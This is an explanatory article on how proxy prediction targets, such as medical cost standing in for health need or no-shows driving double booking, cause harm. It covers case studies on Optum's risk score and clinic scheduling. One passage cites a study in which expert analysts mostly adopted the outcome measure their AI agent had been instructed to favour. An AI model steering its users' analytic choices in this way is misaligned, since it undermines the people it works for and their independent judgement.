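# How proxy targets in low-stakes prediction tasks cause serious harm

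## What a prediction target is and why a stand-in is often used

A prediction target, or *label*, is the recorded outcome that analysts train a statistical model to predict. An insurer's model may predict how much a patient's care will cost next year, and a clinic's model may predict whether a patient will turn up for an appointment. The organisation usually wants these predictions for a further purpose, such as finding the people who most need a nurse's attention. This purpose is the *intended goal*. The organisation often has no data on it, so it predicts a related outcome that it does record, called a *proxy target*.

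Proxies are hard to avoid, and many work well enough. Problems start when a proxy diverges from the goal, which is generally called *objective misspecification*. A model can then predict the proxy accurately while its predictions lead to care, money or attention going to the wrong people. This has happened in tasks that seemed low-risk, such as booking appointments, forecasting the length of a nursing-home stay, and selecting benefit claims for review.

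### From past records to a decision

Imagine a college that wants to offer extra advising to students who are struggling. It has files on 10,000 former students. Each file contains the *features*, which are facts the college knew after the first term, such as grades and attendance. It also contains the *target*, which is whether the student had left the college by the end of the second year. A computer program looks for a formula that predicts the target from the features. It might find, for example, that 40% of students who failed two courses and missed a third of their classes later left. Statisticians call this supervised prediction because every past file includes the target.

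The college now runs the formula on its 2,000 current first-year students. Each student gets a *risk score* between 0 and 1, which the college can use to rank them. The college has 200 advising places, and 200 students score above 0.35, so it sets its *threshold* there. An adviser sees a flag for each student above the threshold and decides what to do, which may be a phone call, an offer of tutoring or nothing.

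Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write the same chain in symbols. With X for the features and Y for the outcome, the score is R(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome among people with those features. The system flags the student when R(X) > t, where t is the threshold. A decision D follows, and only that decision changes anything for the student. The same chain describes a bank that predicts default from credit history and a hospital that predicts sepsis from patient records. Raji and colleagues complain that most work on such systems covers only X, R and Y. In their view, accuracy alone rarely leads to better outcomes.

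### Where errors enter

The college wants to find struggling students whom an adviser could help, but its prediction target is whether a student leaves within two years. That target includes students who transfer to a stronger university and misses those who are failing but stay enrolled. Better data on the same target will not fix this, because a more accurate formula would only identify the transferring students more reliably.

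The records can also mislead because past decisions helped to produce them. Suppose the college advised some of its weakest students in earlier years, and some of them stayed because of it. Their records now make similar students look likely to stay. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this *decision dependency* and give an example from child welfare, where hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. Some families did better because they received services, and a model that doesn't account for this can rate similar families as low-risk. The staff need to know the risk if they do nothing, written E[Y(0) | X], but the raw records give E[Y | X], the risk under whatever staff did in the past.

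A model can also simply be inaccurate, which is the error standard tests are designed to detect. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning tool, had a reported score above 0.80 on a common measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raji and colleagues note that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it.

A flag also partly reflects the college's budget, though it may look like a finding about the student. The college set the threshold at 0.35 because it had 200 places, and it would have flagged 200 students even in a year when 600 were in difficulty.

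Finally, the action does not always help the people at highest risk. A programme in the United States scores people who claim unemployment benefit by how long they are likely to stay on it, and requires those with high scores to take employment and training services. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2003 evaluation by Black and others of one such scoring model. The model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but the predicted length of a claim generally had no relation to how much the services helped the claimant. An agency may still have good moral reasons to serve the worst-off first. Liu and colleagues ask only that it make that choice openly, rather than by default when it adopts a score.

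### Why organisations predict what they already record

The simplest reason to use a stand-in is that data on it already exist. Hospitals and insurers record costs because they have to send and pay bills, and much of the health data that analysts use began as billing data. Liu and colleagues see predicting cost as a natural result of how institutions generate data, though a machine-learning researcher might put it down to naivety.

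Collecting a better measure takes time and money, and sometimes burdens the people being measured. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose targets. One of them, who worked on an online mathematics tutor, wanted to know how well pupils could read. Proper reading tests would have taken hours out of a crowded school calendar, so the team used performance on an early lesson in the software instead, and checked it against the few test scores it had.

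Analysts also have an incentive to choose targets that are easy to predict accurately. Another interviewee set out to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but switched to kidney function when heart disease proved hard to predict. Kidney function was so closely related to the blood measurements already among the features that it became unclear whether the model was predicting anything new. That project demonstrated a method and never reached patients, but the incentive is general, because an analyst can get a good accuracy figure by picking an easier target as well as by improving the model.

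Other people in the organisation also influence the choice of target. One analyst combined several outcomes into a measure of pupils' "engagement", but engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it contradicted their hopes for a new feature. A single outcome they regarded as hard data was easier to defend. Guerdan and colleagues report that their interviewees weighed validity, meaning how well the target matches the concept, alongside predictive performance, simplicity, the resources required and how easily the target would carry over to another site.

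### Problem formulation as a choice

Turning a goal into something a model can predict is called *problem formulation*. Textbooks tend to treat it as a preliminary step. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe observing it over six months of fieldwork, during which one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company.

A subsidiary, described under the pseudonym CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who were looking for a car loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep paying for them. Nobody could define quality precisely, so the business team settled on a working definition that a good lead is a person the dealer can finance. Since dealers had different rules, the task became predicting which dealer would approve which person. But few dealers shared their approval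 decisions with CarCorp, so there was hardly any data for that target.

The team turned to credit scores, which matter a lot to dealers. CarCorp could not legally get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and it had rough ranges for only about a tenth of its leads. According to market research and some industry wisdom, a score above 500 made approval much more likely. So the team chose to predict whether a person's score was above 500. This target was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for whether the person could get financing, which was a proxy for the quality of the lead.

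The two versions would have treated people differently. A model of dealers' decisions would have sent most people to the dealer most likely to accept them, and would have carried over any prejudice in the dealers' past choices. A cut-off at 500 might have kept everyone below it from reaching a dealer. Passi and Barocas decline to say which is fairer, since that depends on what one most wants to protect. They did not see the team debate the question; the team chose based on cost and the available data. In their account, the project ended because the models did barely better than chance on people with scores close to 500, not because "score above 500" was so far from "good lead".

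Analysts now hand some of this work to language models. Zhang and Coston asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, and checked whether the code dealt with decision dependency. Without a hint, the five newest models did so in 34 of 150 child-welfare answers and 3 of 150 healthcare answers. When the request explained in ordinary words how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, they did so in 448 of 450 answers across the three fields. The newest models evidently have the skill, but analysts may not think to describe the situation. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

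### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call such a thing a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this idea to computer systems and argued that many of the harms people blame on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. One example is using care costs to measure care needs. Two equally ill patients will have different costs if one has trouble getting to a doctor.

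A measure can fail even when every entry in the database is correct. Jacobs and Wallach describe the British benefit Universal Credit, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 a month could appear to earn £2,000 if two correctly recorded payments, on 30 March and 29 April, fell within the same window, and could lose benefit as a result.

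Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven aspects. One is whether the measure looks plausible, which is a weak test because most proxies do. Another is *discriminant validity*, which requires that a measure not capture something it should not. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees explained how time spent in hospital can fail this test as a measure of how ill a patient is, since a patient may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff. In policing, models meant to predict reoffending usually predict re-arrest, and Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, point out that a model may be accurate about arrests but quite inaccurate about crime.

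### Calibration

The usual checks on a model do not measure construct validity. One of the most common is *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and actual outcomes, either overall or within each group. In the college example it might look like this:

- Of 100 commuting students with a score of 0.30, 30 leave.
- Of 100 resident students with a score of 0.30, 30 leave.

At this score the model is calibrated for both groups. If 45 of the commuters had left, the score would have understated their risk. But "actual outcome" here means the recorded target. Suppose that most of the commuters who left had failed their courses, while most of the residents who left had moved to better universities. The model would be just as well calibrated, but a college that allocated advising by score would give the commuters too little. *Label choice bias* is a disparity that comes from the choice of target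 rather than from inaccurate prediction of it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider it distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. One reason is that evaluators tend to test a model against the same proxy that its makers trained it on. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that a model can pass such a test because it predicts the proxy accurately, yet be invalid for its purpose.

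### Apparent stakes

Organisations cannot examine every model closely, so many use *stakes-based tiering*, which means setting the amount of scrutiny a system gets by how serious its use appears to be. A tool that advises judges on bail goes into a high tier and faces audits and paperwork. A tool that sorts reminder calls is a *low-tier system*, which faces few checks or none. Some laws and hospital procedures define the tiers, but people also apply them informally. The data scientist with the reading measure told Guerdan and colleagues that the application "isn't high stakes", and that a use such as university admissions might call for a stricter standard of validity. Several interviewees, however, used fixed accuracy cut-offs in every setting. The study's fifteen interviewees were recruited through the researchers' own professional networks and cannot represent the whole profession. The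 pattern is still worrying, because a model can meet an accuracy cut-off while predicting the wrong target, and a looser standard of validity makes that error harder to catch.

Scrutiny takes time and effort, so it seems right to sort prediction systems into tiers and examine most closely those whose mistakes would do the most harm. However, people judge the stakes from what a system is supposed to do, and a system with the wrong target does something else. Sorting systems by their apparent stakes may therefore miss the danger of a wrongly chosen target.

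Here, a "low-stakes" task is one that people treated as administrative, supportive or advisory when they adopted a system for it, however serious the consequences turned out to be. The five cases that follow were chosen because they are unusually well documented. Proxy targets that worked well, or that failed without anyone noticing, are seldom documented as well, so the cases can show how a harmless-looking target does damage but not how common the problem is.

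## Medical cost as a stand-in for health need

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Patients who join get attention from a team of nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use a risk score to decide which patients to consider. Scoring patients looks low-stakes because the programme only adds to ordinary care and a doctor usually has a say in who joins.

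In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used scores. They cite industry estimates that tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. They did not name the product, but reporters soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Outside researchers can rarely examine how a commercial tool works, but this team had the tool's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' later medical records, so it could trace an error to its source.

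### How the hospital used the score

The study covered primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All were insured under contracts that made the hospital bear part of the financial risk if their care cost more than expected.

Each year the software took a patient's insurance claims from the year before, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. Its target was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital then ranked patients by score and applied two thresholds:

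- Above the 97th percentile, it automatically identified the patient for enrolment.
- Between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it referred the patient to their primary-care doctor, who saw some background information and considered whether the programme would help.

### Equal costs and unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the score R was calibrated for both groups, meaning that E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]. They used two different outcomes for Y.

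The score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients, so an auditor who tested the model against cost would have found little wrong with it. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The algorithm did badly at predicting health. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the team also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Judging by earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in the death rate.

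The researchers simulated how this affected places in the programme. They took the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

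The score put too few Black patients above the threshold, even though they made up 17.7% of the patients there and only 11.9% of the sample. They were much sicker on average, so a score that tracked illness would have put still more of them above it. A simple head count would not have revealed this problem, and might even have made the score seem to favour Black patients.

### Why equally sick patients cost different amounts

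The average Black patient in the sample cost more than the average White patient, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients also had less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

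Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting transport, childcare and time off work, and that mistrust and doctors' attitudes also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

Whatever causes the lower spending on Black patients, a model that predicts cost accurately will give them lower scores than equally sick White patients. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because the claims data already reflect the lower spending.

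### The same model with other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted *avoidable cost* (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The team trained the models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest.

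The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. For example, the 3% with the highest predicted total cost accounted for 16.5% of all spending and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions.

| Prediction target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
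| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions captured about 40% more of them than the cost model did, so the researchers are a little generous in describing the three models' performance as notably similar. Still, an analyst could have defended any of the three on accuracy, and the choice among them could nearly double the share of Black patients in the top group.

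The best figure from the label experiment, 26.7%, is far below the simulation's 46.5%, which newspapers quoted widely. The simulation compared patients by the conditions they turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict, and it kept swapping patients until the gap at the threshold was gone. The label experiment is therefore the better guide to what a hospital could gain by changing the target.

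### How much doctors corrected

Optum's main defence was that doctors, not the score, decide who joins. The study's data on actual enrolment allow a partial test of this. Of the people who joined, 19.2% were Black. Randomly picking the same number of people from each score percentile would have made the figure 18.3%, so the doctors' choices, together with the programme's administrative rules, raised the share by less than one percentage point. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have raised it to 26.9%.

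The people who joined also had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, about the same as the 3.4% under random selection. The doctors did not undo the effect of the ranking they received, but this does not prove that they chose badly, because the simulations leave out much that affects enrolment, such as which practice a patient attends.

The study has no data on whom doctors would have chosen without a score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) that audits should always compare an algorithm's decisions with those of people. In unpublished work, Ghani's team had made this comparison in public health, criminal justice and education, and had found the algorithms biased but less so than the people.

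Partners HealthCare in Boston, where study co-author Christine Vogeli worked, used the score more cautiously. Its staff had mapped the patients with high scores and found many of them in wealthy neighbourhoods. According to a trade-press article reposted in Awesome Capital's *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), Partners then added other information, such as chronic conditions, missed appointments and emergency visits, and let primary-care doctors decide whom to enrol. Only about 15% of its candidates came from the score alone. In 2019 it replaced Optum's score with a tool that uses only chronic conditions. Partners noticed the problem from a map, which suggests that a hospital does not always need a formal audit to question a target.

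### The response from Optum and from New York

The researchers contacted Optum after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured people, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

Optum and the researchers then changed only the target, replacing future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was likely, because the measure of bias counts chronic conditions and the new target included health.

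In public, Optum was less accommodating. It thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost". But Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that the company also called both their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading". Optum said the cost forecast was one of many pieces of information that hospitals should use, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important.

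New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* quotes their demand that the company show the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. They also wrote that discriminatory results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The inquiry does not seem to have led to a published finding.

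For its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Scientific American approached eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries, and all declined to comment. The researchers kept working with Optum without pay and offered other health systems free help in finding similar problems, through a new centre at the University of Chicago. As of November 2019, Optum had not said whether it would use the new target in its product.

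### Whether cost was a reasonable target

Predicting cost is reasonable because care-management programmes aim partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most may be the ones on whom a hospital can save the most. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this reasoning. Predicting cost was also normal practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

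*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes between developers who use cost as a proxy for need and those who want to predict cost itself so that they can reduce it. If cost is the intended goal, the target is not misspecified. Optum's defence, that the model did "what it was designed to do", would put Impact Pro among the tools meant to predict cost itself.

This does not fit how Optum marketed Impact Pro, which was as a way to find the people who would benefit most from care-management programmes. The study also describes the score's stated purpose as predicting complex health needs so that a programme could manage them.

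Even for a hospital that cares only about money, total cost is the wrong target, because much of it is spending that care management cannot prevent. A patient with haemophilia may need very expensive medicine every year however well someone coordinates the treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore predict avoidable cost. In the label experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost found more of it than the total-cost model did, and its top group was 21.0% Black instead of 14.1%. So even a hospital with purely financial goals would have had a reason to change the target, and the change would have helped Black patients.

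There is also little evidence that these programmes save money, according to *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, a 2022 study of patients with high needs and high costs.

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, thought the important decision was the hospital's. She said a hospital that targets high-cost patients will miss people who did not get care. Her argument has some merit, because a vendor can sell an accurate cost forecast that a hospital then treats as a measure of need. But the vendor knew what its customers wanted the score for, and it was better placed than most of them to test whether the score was suitable.

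### Cost models that ignore past spending

Two later studies suggest that the target may have been only part of the problem, because a model that predicts cost does less harm when its inputs exclude patients' past costs.

In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested models sold by their own firm, a competitor of Optum. These models predict cost from diagnoses and other details of a patient's claims, but leave out earlier costs and make little use of procedure codes. The test used records of 135,247 Black patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and an equal number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores on one model, White patients had 21.7 chronic conditions on average and Black patients had 21.5, so Rode and Leida did not find the gap reported in the *Science* study.

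The results warrant some caution because the company was testing its own product. The records also contained only insurance claims, so the test could not count undiagnosed illnesses. Rode and Leida acknowledge that this could hide a bias if undiagnosed illness is more common in one group.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain why leaving out information can improve a prediction of health need when cost stands in for need. Adding last year's spending to a patient's current diagnoses will normally improve a prediction of cost. But suppose that, among patients with the same diagnoses, higher spending last year goes with higher cost and lower need. Then adding last year's spending moves the prediction in the wrong direction for need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving it out in this case reduces the average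 squared error on need, provided the prediction is linear in last year's spending. The same holds if last year's spending is unrelated to need among patients with the same diagnoses.

Past spending could plausibly predict future cost while misrepresenting health need. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses on file, but one sees doctors often and spends a lot, while the other rarely gets an appointment. The frequent visitor will probably cost more next year, but the other patient may well be sicker, because their doctors have had fewer chances to record what is wrong.

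Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on artificial patient records that Obermeyer's team had released in place of real ones to protect privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. For each model, they counted how many of the patients it would enrol had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

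A model that uses only diagnoses to predict cost is a useful partial remedy for a hospital without good data on health. It gives two patients with the same diagnoses the same predicted cost, whatever each has actually spent. But it still ranks people by how expensive their illnesses are, which can differ from how much help they need.

### Need and expected benefit

Even with a perfect measure of need, a programme might select the wrong patients, because the sickest people are not always the ones it can help most. In the earlier notation, let Y(0) be the number of times a patient would go into hospital next year if they stayed out of the programme, and Y(1) the number if they joined. Ranking patients by need uses E[Y(0) | X], while ranking them by expected benefit uses E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X].

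Suppose one patient with advanced heart failure would have four hospital stays without the programme and 3.9 with it. Another patient, who keeps running out of insulin, would have two without it and one with it. The heart patient has the greater need, but the programme would prevent ten times as many hospital stays for the patient with diabetes.

Obermeyer and colleagues say that finding the patients who will benefit most is a causal problem, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the sickest benefit most. Jacobs and Wallach describe two substitutions: need stands in for benefit, and cost stands in for need. Replacing cost with chronic conditions fixes only the second.

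This limits what the study can show about harm. It found that Black patients got fewer places than their illnesses warranted, but it did not measure how much those places would have helped them. Brian Powers, a co-author, acknowledged this to Nierengarten (2019) in *Using Algorithms for Population Health Management*, but still thought it reasonable to infer real consequences. He cited moderate-quality evidence that the programmes improve patients' own reports of their health and sometimes prevent emergency visits and hospital admissions. His inference seems fair, though the size of the harm remains unknown.

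Need may be a tolerable guide to benefit on average. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined several kinds of intervention and found that people at high risk seemed to benefit more in most areas. But benefits also varied a great deal in ways that risk did not explain. According to the paper, benefit is hard to predict from limited data. One difficulty is that nobody can observe the same patient both in and out of the programme.

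Some health systems have tried to predict benefit anyway. *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* (DuBard and Jackson, 2018) describes an "Impactability Score" that North Carolina developed before the Optum study appeared. It was for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Analysts took 23,455 patients who had received care management and used a control group of 14,839 to estimate what each would have cost without it. The difference between actual and expected spending became the score's target.

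*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a 2026 study of Medicaid patients, first selects the 30% of patients at highest risk and then ranks them by how many emergency and hospital visits the programme would probably prevent. The ranking comes from a *causal forest*, a method that repeatedly divides past patients into groups to find those for whom a treatment worked better or worse. *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) illustrates how effects can differ between groups with a treatment that reduces adverse events by three percentage points among women over 65 but may increase them by two points among men with lower blood pressure.

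These methods do not remove the proxy problem, because benefit also has to be measured by a proxy. North Carolina's score measures it in money. A patient who finally gets necessary treatment through the programme, after going without it, may cost more than expected and so look like a failure. Counting prevented hospital visits has a similar weakness, since people who seldom reach a hospital have few visits to prevent. If a system selects by risk first, anyone whose risk the model underestimates is never ranked by benefit.

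Ranking by need or by benefit is also a moral choice, and Liu and colleagues want agencies to make it openly. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (2026) presents a benefit-ranking system called PROMETHEUS. To keep such choices visible, the paper asks hospitals to record a patient's need, the intervention likely to help most and the available capacity separately, so that nobody later assumes that a patient who had to wait needed little. It also rules out using the system to control access to urgent, essential or palliative care.

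### Cost prediction in 2025 and 2026

Cost models remain common in American health care, partly because they have other uses. Medicare adjusts its payments to private insurers so that plans do not lose money by accepting sicker members. Predicting cost makes more sense here than in care management, since the payment is supposed to cover the cost. But a formula based on past spending can still set payments too low for people who have had too little care. In August 2025, Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* reported on research into making Medicare's formulas fairer to different racial and ethnic groups.

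Researchers also continue to improve cost prediction for Medicaid. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a 2024 study, used cost data on 2.6 million people in six states. An established model called CDPS underestimated the costs of Black patients and overestimated those of White patients, by $11 to $46 a month. A newer machine-learning model reduced these errors to between $5 and $25. Unlike Optum's model, CDPS was wrong about cost itself. A more accurate model reduces that error, but a hospital that used it to rank patients by need would still be using the wrong target.

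Recent research on care management has paid more attention to predicting benefit, and Partners stopped using its cost-based score years ago. It is hard to tell how many other programmes have done the same, because there seems to be no public count of those that still rank patients by predicted cost.

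## Missed appointments and double booking

Patients often miss outpatient appointments without telling the clinic. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, 2023) gives the average rate worldwide as 23%. Each *no-show* can leave a clinician idle and waste a slot that another patient wanted. Many clinics respond by *double booking*, or giving two patients the same slot in the hope that only one will come. Others phone the patients who seem likely to miss their visit, or offer them transport.

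A model that predicts no-shows can support either response. The stakes seem low because most people would expect a scheduling mistake to cause, at worst, some extra time in a waiting room. The clinic's goal is to get patients seen without wasting staff time. Absence is a proxy for that goal, although it seems like less of one than medical cost because the clinic does want to know who will be absent. A list of absences also doesn't explain why anyone stayed away. The slides in Azara Healthcare's *Predicting Patient No Shows*, which describe one vendor's tool, include the line "We are not predicting why a patient may no show."

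### How a prediction becomes a schedule

Samorani and Harris (2019), in *The Impact of Probabilistic Classifiers on Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows*, built a scheduling system using records of 108,515 appointments at a primary-care clinic. Patients had missed 11.7% of these appointments. The prediction target was whether the patient missed the appointment. The features included the patient's age and past no-shows, the day and month, and the *lead time*, which is the time between booking and the appointment.

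A scheduler has to estimate how often two patients booked together will both come, so it needs a reliable probability for each patient as well as a good ranking. Samorani and Harris therefore compared prediction methods by their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a no-show, 0 otherwise). A lower score is better. AdaBoost ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression did, but its Brier score was worse (0.101 compared with 0.093).

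A second program then assigns patients to slots. There are more patients than slots, so some patients have to share, and the program searches for the schedule with the lowest expected penalty. A common formula for the penalty is C = W + aO + bI, where W is the total time patients spend waiting, O is staff overtime, and I is staff idle time. The weights a and b reflect how much the clinic cares about overtime and idle time relative to waiting.

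Samorani and Harris give an example with six patients and four slots, in which the second and third slots are double-booked. One of the two patients in the second slot doesn't come, so the clinician starts the third slot on time. Both patients in the third slot come, so one of them has to wait until the fourth slot, and the patient booked for the fourth slot has to wait until after closing time. These two patients each wait the length of one slot, and the clinician works one slot of overtime.

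### Who waits

Suppose two patients share a 20-minute slot and each has a 30% chance of not coming. A patient who does come finds the other there 70% of the time, and has to go second in half of those cases. The expected wait is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of a slot, or seven minutes, although each patient waits either 20 minutes or not at all. A patient booked alone has no wait if the clinic is running on time.

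If these two patients share a slot, both will arrive only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and one will then have to wait. Two patients who each had a 10% chance of not coming would both arrive 81% of the time. So a program that minimises total waiting double-books the likely no-shows and gives the more reliable patients their own slots. It also tends to put likely no-shows right after a double-booked slot, where an absence lets the clinician catch up.

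In the example, all the waiting falls on patients who kept their appointments, and seven in ten patients with a score of 30% do keep them. The waiting falls on these patients even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Inaccurate scores make the waits longer. Geisinger's *Using machine learning to predict no-shows and late cancellations* (2020) describes a model for the American health system's neurology appointments and warns that inaccurate overbooking can cause "scheduling collision". If the model gave both patients in the example a 50% chance of not coming, the scheduler would expect both to come a quarter of the time, when both would actually come about half the time.

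### Longer waits for Black patients

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss a visit. State-of-the-art scheduling methods made the Black patients in the data wait about 30% longer than the others.

Jercich reports in *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients* that the data covered about 40,000 appointments at an East Coast clinic, and that the gap remained when the researchers removed socioeconomic factors. This is unsurprising, because a patient who has trouble getting to the clinic probably has past no-shows on record, and those still raise the score.

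The 30% figure comes from schedules that these methods produced using one clinic's records, not from timing patients' waits before and after the clinic adopted such a system. The team also tested its methods on simulated data. The press release, INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), presented the figure more broadly, as a finding about waits at doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities. Another clinic could have a much larger or smaller gap, depending on how much it double-books and how much its patients' no-show rates differ.

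Samorani and colleagues changed what the scheduler minimises and left the prediction alone. Their *race-aware* version minimises the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. When Black patients are expected to wait longer than everyone else, moving them out of shared slots lowers the quantity being minimised, until the other group's wait becomes the longer one. This eliminated the disparity, and the schedules cost about the same as before.

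The team also tried methods that did not consider race explicitly, but none achieved both fairness and efficiency. A scheduler that treated every patient as equally likely to come, for example, would lose the information that makes double booking efficient.

Samorani and colleagues start from the view that it is "fundamentally unethical" to punish Black patients for a lower predicted show rate, and they say that a full ethical argument is beyond their paper. Their view has some support against the objection that patients who are more likely to miss appointments should be the ones to wait, because the patient who waits is one who came. That reason applies just as well to a White patient who depends on an unreliable bus, but the race-aware scheduler equalises waits only between racial groups. Within each group, it can still give the worst slots to the people with the highest scores.

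### The no-show model in Epic's software

Epic Systems' patient-record software, used by many American hospitals, includes a model that predicts missed appointments. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) examined the model before using it and published its account in January 2020. *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The team warned that using such a model for overbooking could systematically divert care from already marginalised people.

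The team rebuilt the model without any personal characteristics, but decided this was not enough. Past no-shows were still an input, and a patient may have missed those visits because they couldn't get time off work. Someone with obesity who finds it hard to move around might make the effort to arrive on time and still find the slot overbooked.

The team therefore allowed clinics to use the prediction only for actions that would help the patient. Twelve clinics adopted the revised model, and their no-show rates fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. The comparison had no control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

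Later accounts have made the case sound worse. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) reports that Epic's tool "apparently encouraged providers to double-book low-income patients", which risked a cycle of more missed visits and more double booking. The UCSF team, however, described a harm it foresaw and took steps to avoid. Its account is good evidence that using the model for overbooking was risky, but it does not show that any patient was double-booked because of the model.

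There is better evidence on how well the model predicts. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, report that more than 142 healthcare organisations use it. They tested its first version on 92,457 patients at twelve community clinics in north Texas. Its ranking accuracy was 0.58, only a little better than chance. The average score was almost exactly right, but scores were too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

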